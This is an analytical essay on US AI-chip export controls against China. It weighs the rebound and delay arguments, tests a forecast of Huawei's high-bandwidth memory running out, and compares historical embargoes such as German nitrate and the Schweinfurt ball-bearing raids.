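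Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they note that both countries' governments were encouraging open-source AI before the chip controls. The controls may well have strengthened China's preference for open models, but the GitHub data cannot show by how much. American developers also benefit from open publication because they can download the models. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, although American patents almost never do.

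### How much did the controls add?

As supporters of the controls point out, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the rebound argument holds only if the controls made China try harder or succeed faster. The CSIS study of equipment makers traces the goal to a 2006 government plan. A 2015 roadmap set targets such as making 30 per cent of the equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre chips at home by 2025 and building an EUV machine before 2030. Research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers was already growing very quickly before the 2022 controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. But the figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which is an important gap because so much of the rebound argument is about Huawei.

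An example Brookings gives about bank cards also counts against the rebound argument. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market and accepted worse service for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Brookings uses this to explain why Beijing refuses Nvidia's chips today. But China protected UnionPay without any American export control to provoke it, so it might have protected Huawei without export controls too.

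Counting only from 2022 slightly understates the evidence for the rebound argument, though, because Chinese companies had already reacted to earlier restrictions. In April 2018 Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and China's leaders treated this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, which took more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

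The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a 2007 rule in which the United States restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The firms that lost access increased their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the others. Private firms accounted for most of the response. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patent filings, but only from about two a year per hundred firms to about nine.

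This evidence supports the rebound argument, but it has limits. The increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues match each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, although the patent results hold up. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research lasted or made the firms more productive. The rule also covered various industrial goods, many of them probably easier to replace than an EUV machine.

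Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that being on the Entity List reduced Chinese firms' revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but did not on average drive them out of business. Some of this decline may be only apparent, because a listed firm can move work to a new affiliate that the data do not connect with it. The study also did not measure research, and a company can do more research after losing its foreign suppliers and still end up smaller.

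The controls therefore seem to have added more motivation than capacity. China already had the goal and many of the subsidies. The restrictions from 2018 onwards gave private companies a reason to share the goal, and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. CSIS describes the resulting localisation drive as more unified and urgent. But the 2022 rules also cut off help from foreign makers of chipmaking machines, which until then could train Chinese customers, repair their equipment and sometimes do contract research with them on advanced processes.

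Beijing's refusal of the H200 also suggests that Huawei would keep its protected market even if the US lifted the controls. Brookings's account of a permanently lost market is a strong argument that the controls were a mistake, but it gives little reason to expect that removing them would achieve much.

### Delay without a ceiling

The third group is about how China's AI would have developed without controls. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by the historian Chris Miller, starts with an EUV machine that SMIC was due to receive in 2019 before the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale. Otherwise, SMIC would probably have bought many more, and Beijing would have supported it with public money. Miller thinks SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC. Western companies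 would have invested less, expecting SMIC to push down profits, and China's memory maker CXMT would have had an easier path to advanced HBM.

According to Miller, China is in reality a marginal producer of AI chips. This alternative history can't be checked, and it may be too generous to SMIC, because Intel and Samsung have EUV machines and still trail TSMC. But even if SMIC had done much less well than this history supposes, it would probably have made far more AI chips than it actually did.

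Miller's comparison also shows how the rebound and delay arguments can both be partly right. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers, but Huawei can supply fewer chips to them if sales of chipmaking machines are banned too. Chinese companies still wanted large numbers of American chips because SMIC could not make enough chips.

Miller thinks the controls greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking but did not seriously slow improvements in the best Chinese models. Lennart Heim explains in a RAND commentary how both could be true. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a country with less compute can match them by concentrating its chips on training.

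Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and spends 5 on its best model. A rival with 10 units can match that training run and has 5 left for everything else, compared with the leader's 95. The two best models are equally good, but the leader has 19 times as much compute for experiments, other models and customers. (The numbers are invented, but RAND puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one. The shares in its own chart, 77 and 12 per cent, imply a little over six to one.)

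This works only while the largest training run is small enough for the rival. If the leader's next model takes 20 units, the rival has to wait until it has more chips, accept a much slower run or find a more efficient method. Heim, like Amodei, therefore thought the controls might matter more as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to run as a single system. The rival can still reach 20 units eventually, so the controls may delay it for longer as runs grow, but they don't cap its progress.

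The evidence that China lacked compute for running models was mixed when Miller wrote in July 2025. DeepSeek had restricted access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it could not meet demand. But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly managed data centres. Miller speculates that the controls led state-owned firms to buy chips they did not need by signalling to Beijing that such chips were important. Leading developers can face a shortage while other firms' chips sit idle, and the warnings from Tencent and Alibaba in November 2026 suggest that this shortage was real.

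Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They think controls on chipmaking machines can hold fairly well, because the machines are large, few and difficult to maintain, but chips are small and easy to hide. They also expect Chinese companies to make products that are nearly as good as Western ones, and to use the revenue to improve them. Some of their evidence is rather weak. For example, they cite a very fast transistor from Peking University, but a laboratory result does not show that a factory could use the design to make millions of chips.

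Others think even a temporary delay is worth having. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that the controls buy time, and that what matters is how the United States and its allies use it. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, but thinks it will remain a fast follower in AI as long as the United States keeps its lead in compute. Brookings thinks American companies have lost the Chinese market because of the controls, but it also says that a shortage of compute has left Chinese models months behind.

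Like the supporters' reply about leaks, the delay argument can fit almost any result. Its proponents can say the controls caused a delay if Chinese models are behind, and that the delay has ended if those models catch up. To test the argument, someone has to say in advance how long the delay will be and whether it will grow.

### How much a delay is worth

How much a one-year delay matters depends on what happens in that year. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) uses this point to argue for selling China more chips. Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at every kind of thinking. If it were only a few years away, and only the best American chips could produce it, a short delay might give the United States a permanent advantage. If it were far off, strict controls would mostly shut American companies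 out of their largest foreign market and make room for Chinese replacements.

Brookings chose the second possibility because AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". That premise is now out of date, because the strongest models kept improving quickly during the rest of 2026. The June article on the lost Chinese market has a similar problem, since it describes the improvement between model generations as marginal.

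The February article's conditional argument that rapid AI progress makes a delay more valuable is still useful, although rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is near or that only American chips can produce it. Timing also affects the harm from a rebound, in which restrictions help create a strong Chinese chip industry. Huawei says that a new way of stacking circuits will let its chips match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. A strong Chinese industry may arrive too late to change the result if the most important years for AI come before then, but helping to create it could be a very serious mistake if the competition lasts for decades.

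### Where the three positions part

Most of the disagreements are about facts, and records of chips, factories and models can help settle them. But two people who accept the same evidence could still judge the controls differently if they disagree about what counts as success. Writers within each group also differ, so the table gives typical answers.

| Question | Controls will hold China down | Controls will fail or rebound | Controls will only delay |
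|---|---|---|---|
| How much foreign compute will China get despite the rules? | Little, if Washington enforces them | Plenty, or too little to matter because Chinese chips replace it | A good deal, but less than with free trade |
| How fast will China's chip industry grow without the best machines? | Too slowly to keep up with Nvidia | Quickly, because it has guaranteed customers | More slowly than it would have, but it will keep improving |
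| Would China have kept buying American chips without the controls? | Only until its own were ready | Yes, and this would have held Huawei back | Yes, for as long as Chinese factories could not meet demand |
| Do lost Chinese sales hurt American research? | Not noticeably | Yes, increasingly | Perhaps, so governments should support research |
| Who benefits most from better algorithms? | The country with more chips to use them on | The country that is short of chips | The leader at the frontier, and followers at levels already reached |
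| What counts as success? | Keeping the best models or most of the compute | Having the world build on American technology | Having more AI in use, and using the time well |
| When will the advantage matter most? | In the next few years | Over the long run | It depends on how quickly AI advances |

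## Forecasts that a rival will run out, tested on Huawei's memory supply

When a restricted country relies on supplies it bought before the restrictions, analysts can forecast when they will run out by dividing the stock by the rate of use. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis made such a forecast for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Huawei's Ascend chips. It predicted that China would use up its foreign HBM by the end of the year, and that Chinese memory would then be enough for at most 300,000 of Huawei's best chips in 2026. A year later the research group Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips.

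### Stock divided by use

The simplest depletion forecast is a single division:

T = S / b

S is a country's stock, b is the amount it uses each year, and T is the number of years until the stock runs out. A country that has 10 million stacks of memory and uses 5 million a year will run out in two years.

A fuller account also includes what comes in:

next year's stock = this year's stock + L + G + H − (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + …)

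L stands for lawful imports, G for smuggled goods and H for home production. The terms in brackets are the uses of memory. Factories make n₁ chips of one type, and each chip needs an amount a₁ of memory, including any the factory spoils. The corresponding figures for another type are n₂ and a₂.

A forecaster who uses the simple formula b = n × a assumes that L, G and H are zero and that factories make one type of chip, at a steady rate and to a fixed recipe. These assumptions may be fine for a few months, but they get worse over a year or two because the shortage raises the price of memory. Higher prices make smuggling and new memory factories more profitable, and give engineers more reason to design chips that need less memory.

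The two versions also differ about what happens once the stock is gone. In the fuller version, production falls to the rate the inflows can support instead of stopping. For a single type of chip, that rate is (L + G + H) / a. The harm from running out therefore depends on the inflows as well as on when the stock runs out.

### The forecast of September 2025

In SemiAnalysis's forecast, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues counted 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that China had acquired, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. That was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which hold eight stacks each. They put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs.

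For 2026, they included domestic production in their forecast. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They explicitly excluded smuggling. They also considered the slower memory used in phones and graphics cards, but judged it unsuitable for leading language models.

The simple formula gives a later date than the end of 2025. Huawei's 653,000 910Cs would need about 5.2 million stacks, and the other 152,000 chips would need about 0.6 million if they were all the older 910B, which holds four. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, which raises the total to about 7.3 million stacks a year. At that rate, a stock of 13 million that was full in January 2025 would last 1.8 years, until about October 2026. It would run out by December 2025 only if other Chinese chipmakers and Huawei's earlier production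 had together taken nearly 6 million stacks.

Patel and colleagues made a similar forecast for logic dies. They expected the nearly three million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei to run out by about June 2026, and Notebookcheck reported that the supply would last until that summer. But Patel and colleagues expected China's own chipmaker, SMIC, to be making enough dies by then, so running out of TSMC dies would matter much less than running out of foreign HBM, which CXMT could not yet replace.

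### Where the extra chips came from

Epoch AI estimated which kinds of memory each Ascend model could use and how much of each kind Huawei could get. The table compares its estimate with the SemiAnalysis forecast, and the last column is measured from the midpoint of the forecast range.

| Source of memory | Forecast for 2026, made in September 2025 | Estimate for 2026, made in September 2026 | Share of the miss |
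|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | None | 750,000 chips | 61% |
| Foreign HBM left in the stockpile | None | 280,000 | 23% |
| Stockpiled HBM saved because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 | None | 150,000 | 12% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | None, by assumption | 80,000 | 7% |
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 | −3% |
| Total | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1.5 million | 100% |

If anything, SemiAnalysis's forecast of Chinese HBM was slightly too high. Epoch AI expects the 240,000 chips to be a version of the new Ascend 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 128 in a 910C. Together they would contain about 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM, while SemiAnalysis forecast 32 to 38 million. Nearly all of the overall forecast error came from terms that SemiAnalysis had set to zero.

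Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their forecast assumed there would be no smuggling, so a fair test leaves out the 230,000 chips that smuggling made possible. Without those chips, Epoch AI's total is still 1.27 million.

Counting chips exaggerates the forecast's error somewhat, because the newer chips are weaker. A 950 has about half the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, and a 910C has about four fifths. The forecast was equivalent to roughly 220,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to 880,000. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about four in compute, compared with five or six in number of chips.

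### How firm the 1.5 million is

Epoch AI's figure is a modelled estimate for a year that has not ended, and parts of it are doubtful. The 750,000 chips without HBM are 950PRs, and that number began as Huawei's target for the year, according to two insiders cited in a March report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026). Mass production was due to start in April, with full shipments only in the second half.

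Huawei also describes the 950PR's memory as its own form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to phone memory. The chip reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of a 910C, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for ordinary HBM. This is good indirect evidence, but Huawei has not said how or where it makes the memory.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look less certain. CXMT had planned to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but had not ordered mass production when Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* appeared. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume. If none of the 240,000 chips arrived this year, the total would fall to 1.26 million. Also excluding the chips that depend on smuggling would leave about a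 million, still more than three times the forecast.

Outside reporting gives the model's total some support. Epoch AI notes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Zijing Wu of the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up 60 per cent from 2025. The number of chips would nearly double, so the revenue forecast is consistent with the total only if the average price fell. That is possible, because the 950PR started the year about a third cheaper than the 910C, but the revenue figure is a weak check on the number of chips.

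### Announced controls invite hoarding

The 13 million stacks were partly a product of the controls. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States planned to restrict HBM, according to CSIS, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Washington announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that last month, about 60 per cent of all the stacks it supplied directly. Samsung had failed to win a place in Western AI chips and had plenty of HBM to sell.

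A forecaster who estimated the stock from China's ordinary purchases would therefore have missed more than half of it. SemiAnalysis avoided this mistake because it counted the stockpile after the rush. The same problem arises with chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls on them about six months late, or never, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to go on the Entity List, but Washington did not list it.

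Even a good count of the stock may not give a reliable date. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks, assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, and subtracts 7.6 million for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and in 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after packaging losses. If Huawei's share had been 90 per cent, enough would remain for 410,000, and if it had been 70 per cent, 150,000. Because the remainder is much smaller than the starting stock, a modest error in the stock causes a very large error in the remainder.

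### Smuggling is hard to set at any number

Patel and colleagues had good reason to leave smuggling out of their forecast. They had earlier exposed a scheme in which two distributors sold HBM to China attached to chips that did not work, and they believed this route had closed, though they warned that there could be others. The condition "assuming no smuggling" made the forecast useful for showing what strict enforcement might achieve but much less useful as a prediction, because the shortage it described would give smugglers more reason to find another route.

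By late 2026, at least one route for smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China was in use. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes it, citing an investigation by The Information, a technology news site. A chip design firm makes processors too weak to be useful in a data centre, and packaging companies outside China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them across the border. Workshops then melt the solder and lift off the memory stacks, breaking many of them.

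Setting the inflow to zero was wrong, but no one has a reliable figure for how much memory arrives this way. Epoch AI estimates smuggling by treating unusually high revenue at the two distributors as HBM sales, at an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

Prices suggest that smugglers bring in much less HBM than Chinese companies want. A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, cost about $4,000 in China in November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. HBM is also scarce outside China, and prices have risen there too, but Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) found that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times what others do.

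### Recipes and uses can change

The main error in the forecast was the assumption that a useful Ascend chip needs HBM. Huawei makes the 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT has scarce, fast HBM, and the 950PR has slower memory that is easier to get.

Fast memory matters most while a chip is generating an answer, as with the H20. Before that, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. Slow memory hurts performance much less in this step, so Huawei used it in the 950PR and saved the HBM for chips that generate the answers.

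SemiAnalysis was partly right about slower memory. The 950PR is poor at generating long answers, which also makes up much of the later stage of training. But a data centre doesn't need every chip to be good at everything. RTHK reported in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, and that customers liked its response speed and better compatibility with Nvidia's software.

Chips that do contain HBM also changed in the number and size of the stacks they use. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, while the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT needs four stacks of 24. Before losses, a million stacks would supply 125,000 of the older chip or 250,000 of the newer one. Huawei can't simply double its output this way, because the new stacks are harder to make and its old Samsung memory can't be used in the 950DT. But a forecast that counts stacks uses a unit whose size can change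 from one chip to the next.

Companies can also move scarce chips to different users. Reuters reported that the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, to 100,000 processors, partly by giving up processors it had meant to use itself. A large developer may therefore feel a national shortage later than smaller companies do.

### Chips outlast the stock that made them

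Running out of memory would also do less immediate damage than running out of fuel or missiles. A power station burns its coal, and Russia has to replace each missile it fires, but Huawei's customers could keep using the Ascend chips they already had.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, about 1.3 million in total. Even if the forecast of 275,000 more in 2026 had been exactly right, that total would have grown by about a fifth. The forecast described a fall in production, which could easily be mistaken for a fall in China's total compute.

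Patel and colleagues went further, writing that Nvidia and AMD would have effectively no competition in China once the memory ran out. This assumes that a shortage of one input determines what a whole industry can do. Huawei also shipped only about 812,000 of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese companies sold at home in 2025, according to data from the market research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Some of the other companies also need HBM, but a forecast about Huawei's stockpile is weak evidence about theirs.

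### The Commerce Department's 200,000

American officials made a similar underestimate in 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler, who told a congressional hearing that June that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for the year was "at or below 200,000". IDC's later count of 812,000 is four times as high and very close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

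The figures may not measure the same thing. Capacity is what factories can make, while IDC counted what Huawei shipped, including any chips it had finished earlier. IDC also seems to count weaker chips than the other sources do. It reports that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, nearly half as many as the 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia made for the whole world. That is hard to believe unless the 2.2 million include less powerful models. IDC's Huawei figure may also include weaker chips, but SemiAnalysis reached almost the same total counting only Ascends, most of them 910Cs.

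A confusion between dies and chips can't explain the gap either. A 910C contains two dies, so SemiAnalysis's 2025 total would be nearly 1.5 million if it had counted dies. Judging by TrendForce's account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have used the 200,000 figure more loosely, for "advanced chips" such as those in AI training or smartphones. But that figure can't have included phone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

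Kessler may have meant chips that China could make without foreign parts. An examination of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so such a count would have left out much of Huawei's output. That reading would make the estimate more reasonable but much less useful, since a customer can use a chip wherever its parts come from. Patel and colleagues thought the figure was far too low even for Chinese factories, because SMIC could already make far more dies than that.

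Most likely, Commerce was counting roughly the same chips and got the number badly wrong, perhaps because it gave too little weight to the stockpiles. The Wall Street Journal had already published a better figure that spring, reporting that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs during the year. Kessler did warn Congress against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly.

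The low numbers also appeared in later work. McGuire cited SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. This looks like a slip, because SemiAnalysis gave a very similar range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. SemiAnalysis had published the 805,000 figure three months earlier, and it almost exactly matches McGuire's aggressive case.

### What the forecast got right

SemiAnalysis got the date and the number of chips wrong, but it was right that memory was Huawei's bottleneck. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Reuters reported that the price of a 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because HBM had become more expensive. By November, Huawei was asking some customers to find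 their own memory.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies it could get. The estimate was probably optimistic, since it depended on SMIC giving much of its capacity to Ascend chips. But even if Huawei could make only half that many with enough HBM, the memory shortage has kept it from making a great many chips.

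The gap with Nvidia also stayed very large. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6 per cent across Epoch AI's uncertainty range. If SemiAnalysis had been exactly right, Huawei's share would have been about 1 per cent, so the forecast's error was very large relative to Huawei's output but hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia.

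### Mistakes in the other direction

Huawei beat the forecast, but judging whether the controls failed also requires comparing its growth with Nvidia's. Huawei's output nearly doubled in a year, from about 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, while Nvidia's rose by about a third, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Huawei was catching up in number of chips, but the gap in chip quality widened, as McGuire had expected. As a result, Huawei's compute output probably fell from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to less than 4. The two percentages come from McGuire and Epoch AI, who measure compute a little differently.

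Substitutes also cost more than a count of chips suggests. Epoch AI compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming that the Huawei chip would cost $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and about the same memory speed. If the Huawei chip costs $37,000, as Reuters reported, Nvidia's advantage per dollar rises to more than six times in arithmetic and about two times in memory speed. Some of that high price reflects the worldwide shortage of HBM, and Chinese companies can't freely buy a B300 at $40,000. But even at that price, the Huawei chip has half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so it only partly replaces the restricted chip.

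Smuggled memory is also an expensive substitute. Four units at $4,000 each would add $16,000 to the cost of a 96-gigabyte 950DT, more than 40% of its price.

### The next run-out date

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile of foreign HBM during 2026, a year later than SemiAnalysis forecast. This should be fairly easy to check, because most of the old memory suits the 910C and doesn't fit the 950DT. If Huawei is still making several hundred thousand 910Cs in 2027, the stockpile was larger than Epoch AI thought, Huawei used it more slowly, or more memory of the same kind reached Huawei despite the restrictions.

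If the forecast is right, the effect should be serious but limited. Without the 430,000 910Cs, and with everything else unchanged, Huawei's 2026 output would fall by 29 per cent to 1.07 million chips. Its compute output would fall by nearly 40 per cent, because the 910C is the stronger chip. More memory from CXMT or more chips that don't use HBM could make up some of this loss in 2027.

Huawei seems to be counting on foreign memory as well as Chinese memory. According to the report that Stan relays, Huawei told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. A chip that advanced probably can't use the old stockpile, so Huawei appears to expect the smuggling to continue.

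## What earlier embargoes did: nitrates, bearings, oil and computers

Predictions that a country cannot manage without some foreign input long predate the one about Huawei's memory, and their record is mixed. In the First World War, Germany replaced the Chilean nitrate it needed for explosives. In the Second World War, it withstood raids on its ball-bearing plants but not the bombing of its synthetic oil plants. The Soviet bloc built computers despite Western controls but still fell further behind. China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, a year after the United States refused to license Intel chips for other Chinese machines.

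People who made such predictions often expected quick results. In 1899, the Russian banker Ivan Bloch calculated that a major war would leave Britain without food after three months (Harrison 2023, *Economic Warfare*). Britain later fought for more than four years without famine. Some planners expected slower results. British naval intelligence, which had been working on a blockade since 1905, thought that its effect "would take time to produce" (Kramer, *Naval Blockade of Germany*).

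### Chilean nitrate, 1914

Nitrogen compounds are used in fertilisers and explosives. Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, according to *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015). Nitrate from Chile supplied 116,000 tons of this, and ammonia from gasworks supplied another 92,000. Processes that take nitrogen from the air supplied only 14,500 tons, some of it from Norway.

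In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that an enemy could stop the nitrate trade by blocking Chile's few harbours. "Without saltpetre [nitrate] the best military is almost helpless", he wrote. In December 1914 the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands and ended Germany's direct supply. The German army had captured more than 20,000 tons of nitrate at Antwerp, but this was about ten days' supply at the peacetime rate of use.

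Germany already had two ways to replace imported nitrate. The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at very high pressure to form ammonia, and the chemical company BASF had used it to make fertiliser at Oppau since September 1913. In the older cyanamide process, hot calcium carbide absorbs nitrogen, and steam then turns the product into ammonia. Explosives makers needed nitric acid, so chemists also had to convert the ammonia into acid on a large scale. BASF found a suitable catalyst for this in mid-1914, signed a contract with the government in January 1915 and began making concentrated acid that May.

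Cyanamide works supplied much of Germany's wartime fixed nitrogen, although the Haber-Bosch process usually gets the credit. In 1918 Hoechst, which had built its production on cyanamide, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. By then BASF had opened a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna. On Travis's figures, the two processes together were fixing nitrogen at a rate of more than 300,000 tons a year near the end of the war, well above Germany's total consumption in 1913.

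1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America* repeats a common claim that Germany would have lost by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen. The claim may be too strong, because a plant in the Ruhr was already making nitric acid from coke-oven ammonia, and its owners had offered to build twenty more. But these plants also depended on a chemical industry that no other country could match.

Much of the burden fell on farmers. The German army took nitrogen that would have gone on the fields, as well as men and horses, and farm output fell by about 40 per cent. By Kramer's figures, between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) attributes at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade, and the rest to the collapse of German farming.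 That estimate counts only lost food imports as an effect of the blockade. The blockade also caused some of the fertiliser shortage, so its true share was probably higher.

Germany therefore kept its guns supplied until 1918, and it lost the war for other reasons. Synthetic nitrogen later took most of Chile's market.

### What officials learned from the blockade

Many officials came away from the First World War with too much faith in economic pressure. Nicholas Mulder follows them in *The Economic Weapon*, a history of sanctions between the wars. According to Schaefer, Sluga and Mulder (2022), in *Book Forum*, they wrongly convinced themselves that the blockade had won the war. British Treasury thinking then turned from blocking a country's imports to refusing to buy its exports, according to a review of the book published by the CIA. A country that could not earn foreign money would have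 to spend its reserves, which planners treated as a stock that would run down, like food or oil.

Fifty-two countries joined an embargo on Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Italy's government had stockpiled raw materials and restricted the movement of money, and according to the New Statesman, it asked women to give up their jewellery so that it could melt down the gold. Italy conquered Ethiopia in May 1936, before its reserves ran out.

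The League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions against Italy. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) finds that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal, but was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included the heavy residues it used. The sanctions failed partly because Italy prepared for them, and partly because the League did not withhold oil, the import Italy could least replace.

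### Ball bearings, 1943

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and aircraft turn with little friction. American planners in the Second World War noticed that plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's ball bearings. They expected that destroying these plants would cripple German arms production in general.

The best account comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which sent civilians and officers into Germany to examine factories and captured records and to question officials. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints its summary reports. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and bearing production there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level in September. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage. But the Americans lost 36 bombers in the first raid and 62 of 228 in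 the second, and did not return for four months.

During the pause, Germany appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials, and moved production to scattered sites. The raids had damaged the factory buildings much more than the machines inside them. Arms makers drew on their stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types. Some sent motorcycle couriers to Schweinfurt for cases of bearings, so supplies may have been barely sufficient. By autumn 1944 bearing production was back to its pre-raid level, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

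The raids never came close to eliminating Germany's supply of bearings. If Schweinfurt made half the national supply and lost 65 per cent of its output, the country lost about a third. Germany's experience is good evidence that it could absorb a loss of that size for a few months, but much weaker evidence of what a complete and lasting loss would have done.

### Olson's argument: uses are essential, goods are not

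The economist Mancur Olson used the Schweinfurt raids to explain why attacks on supposedly essential goods often achieve less than expected. According to a VoxEU commentary on his work, German manufacturers before the raids put ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would have done. When supplies fell, they gave up those uses first and kept the ball bearings for machines that needed them.

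In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), Olson made this a general rule. A rich country uses every important good for many purposes, some vital and some trivial, and Olson wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". If the country loses a little of a good, it gives up the least valuable use. A small loss of food therefore does no more harm than a small loss of anything else with the same price, however vital food as a whole may be.

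Suppose a country uses 100 tons of a metal each year: 20 tons in weapons, worth 10 points a ton; 30 tons in lorries, worth 3 points a ton; and 50 tons in railings, worth 1 point a ton. If an embargo removes half the metal, the country can stop making railings and still make as many weapons and lorries as before. It loses 50 of its 340 points, or 15 per cent. A forecaster who assumed that every use would shrink equally would have predicted half as many weapons. But if the embargo removes 90 tons, the country has to stop making railings and lorries and make half as many weapons, which loses it 240 points, or 71 per cent.

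For the same reason, assuming that a product always needs the same inputs is misleading. Patel and colleagues assumed that a useful Ascend chip needed high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei kept that memory for the chips that needed it most. Olson criticised wartime planners for the same kind of mistake, because they assumed fixed inputs for every product in their models of the economy.

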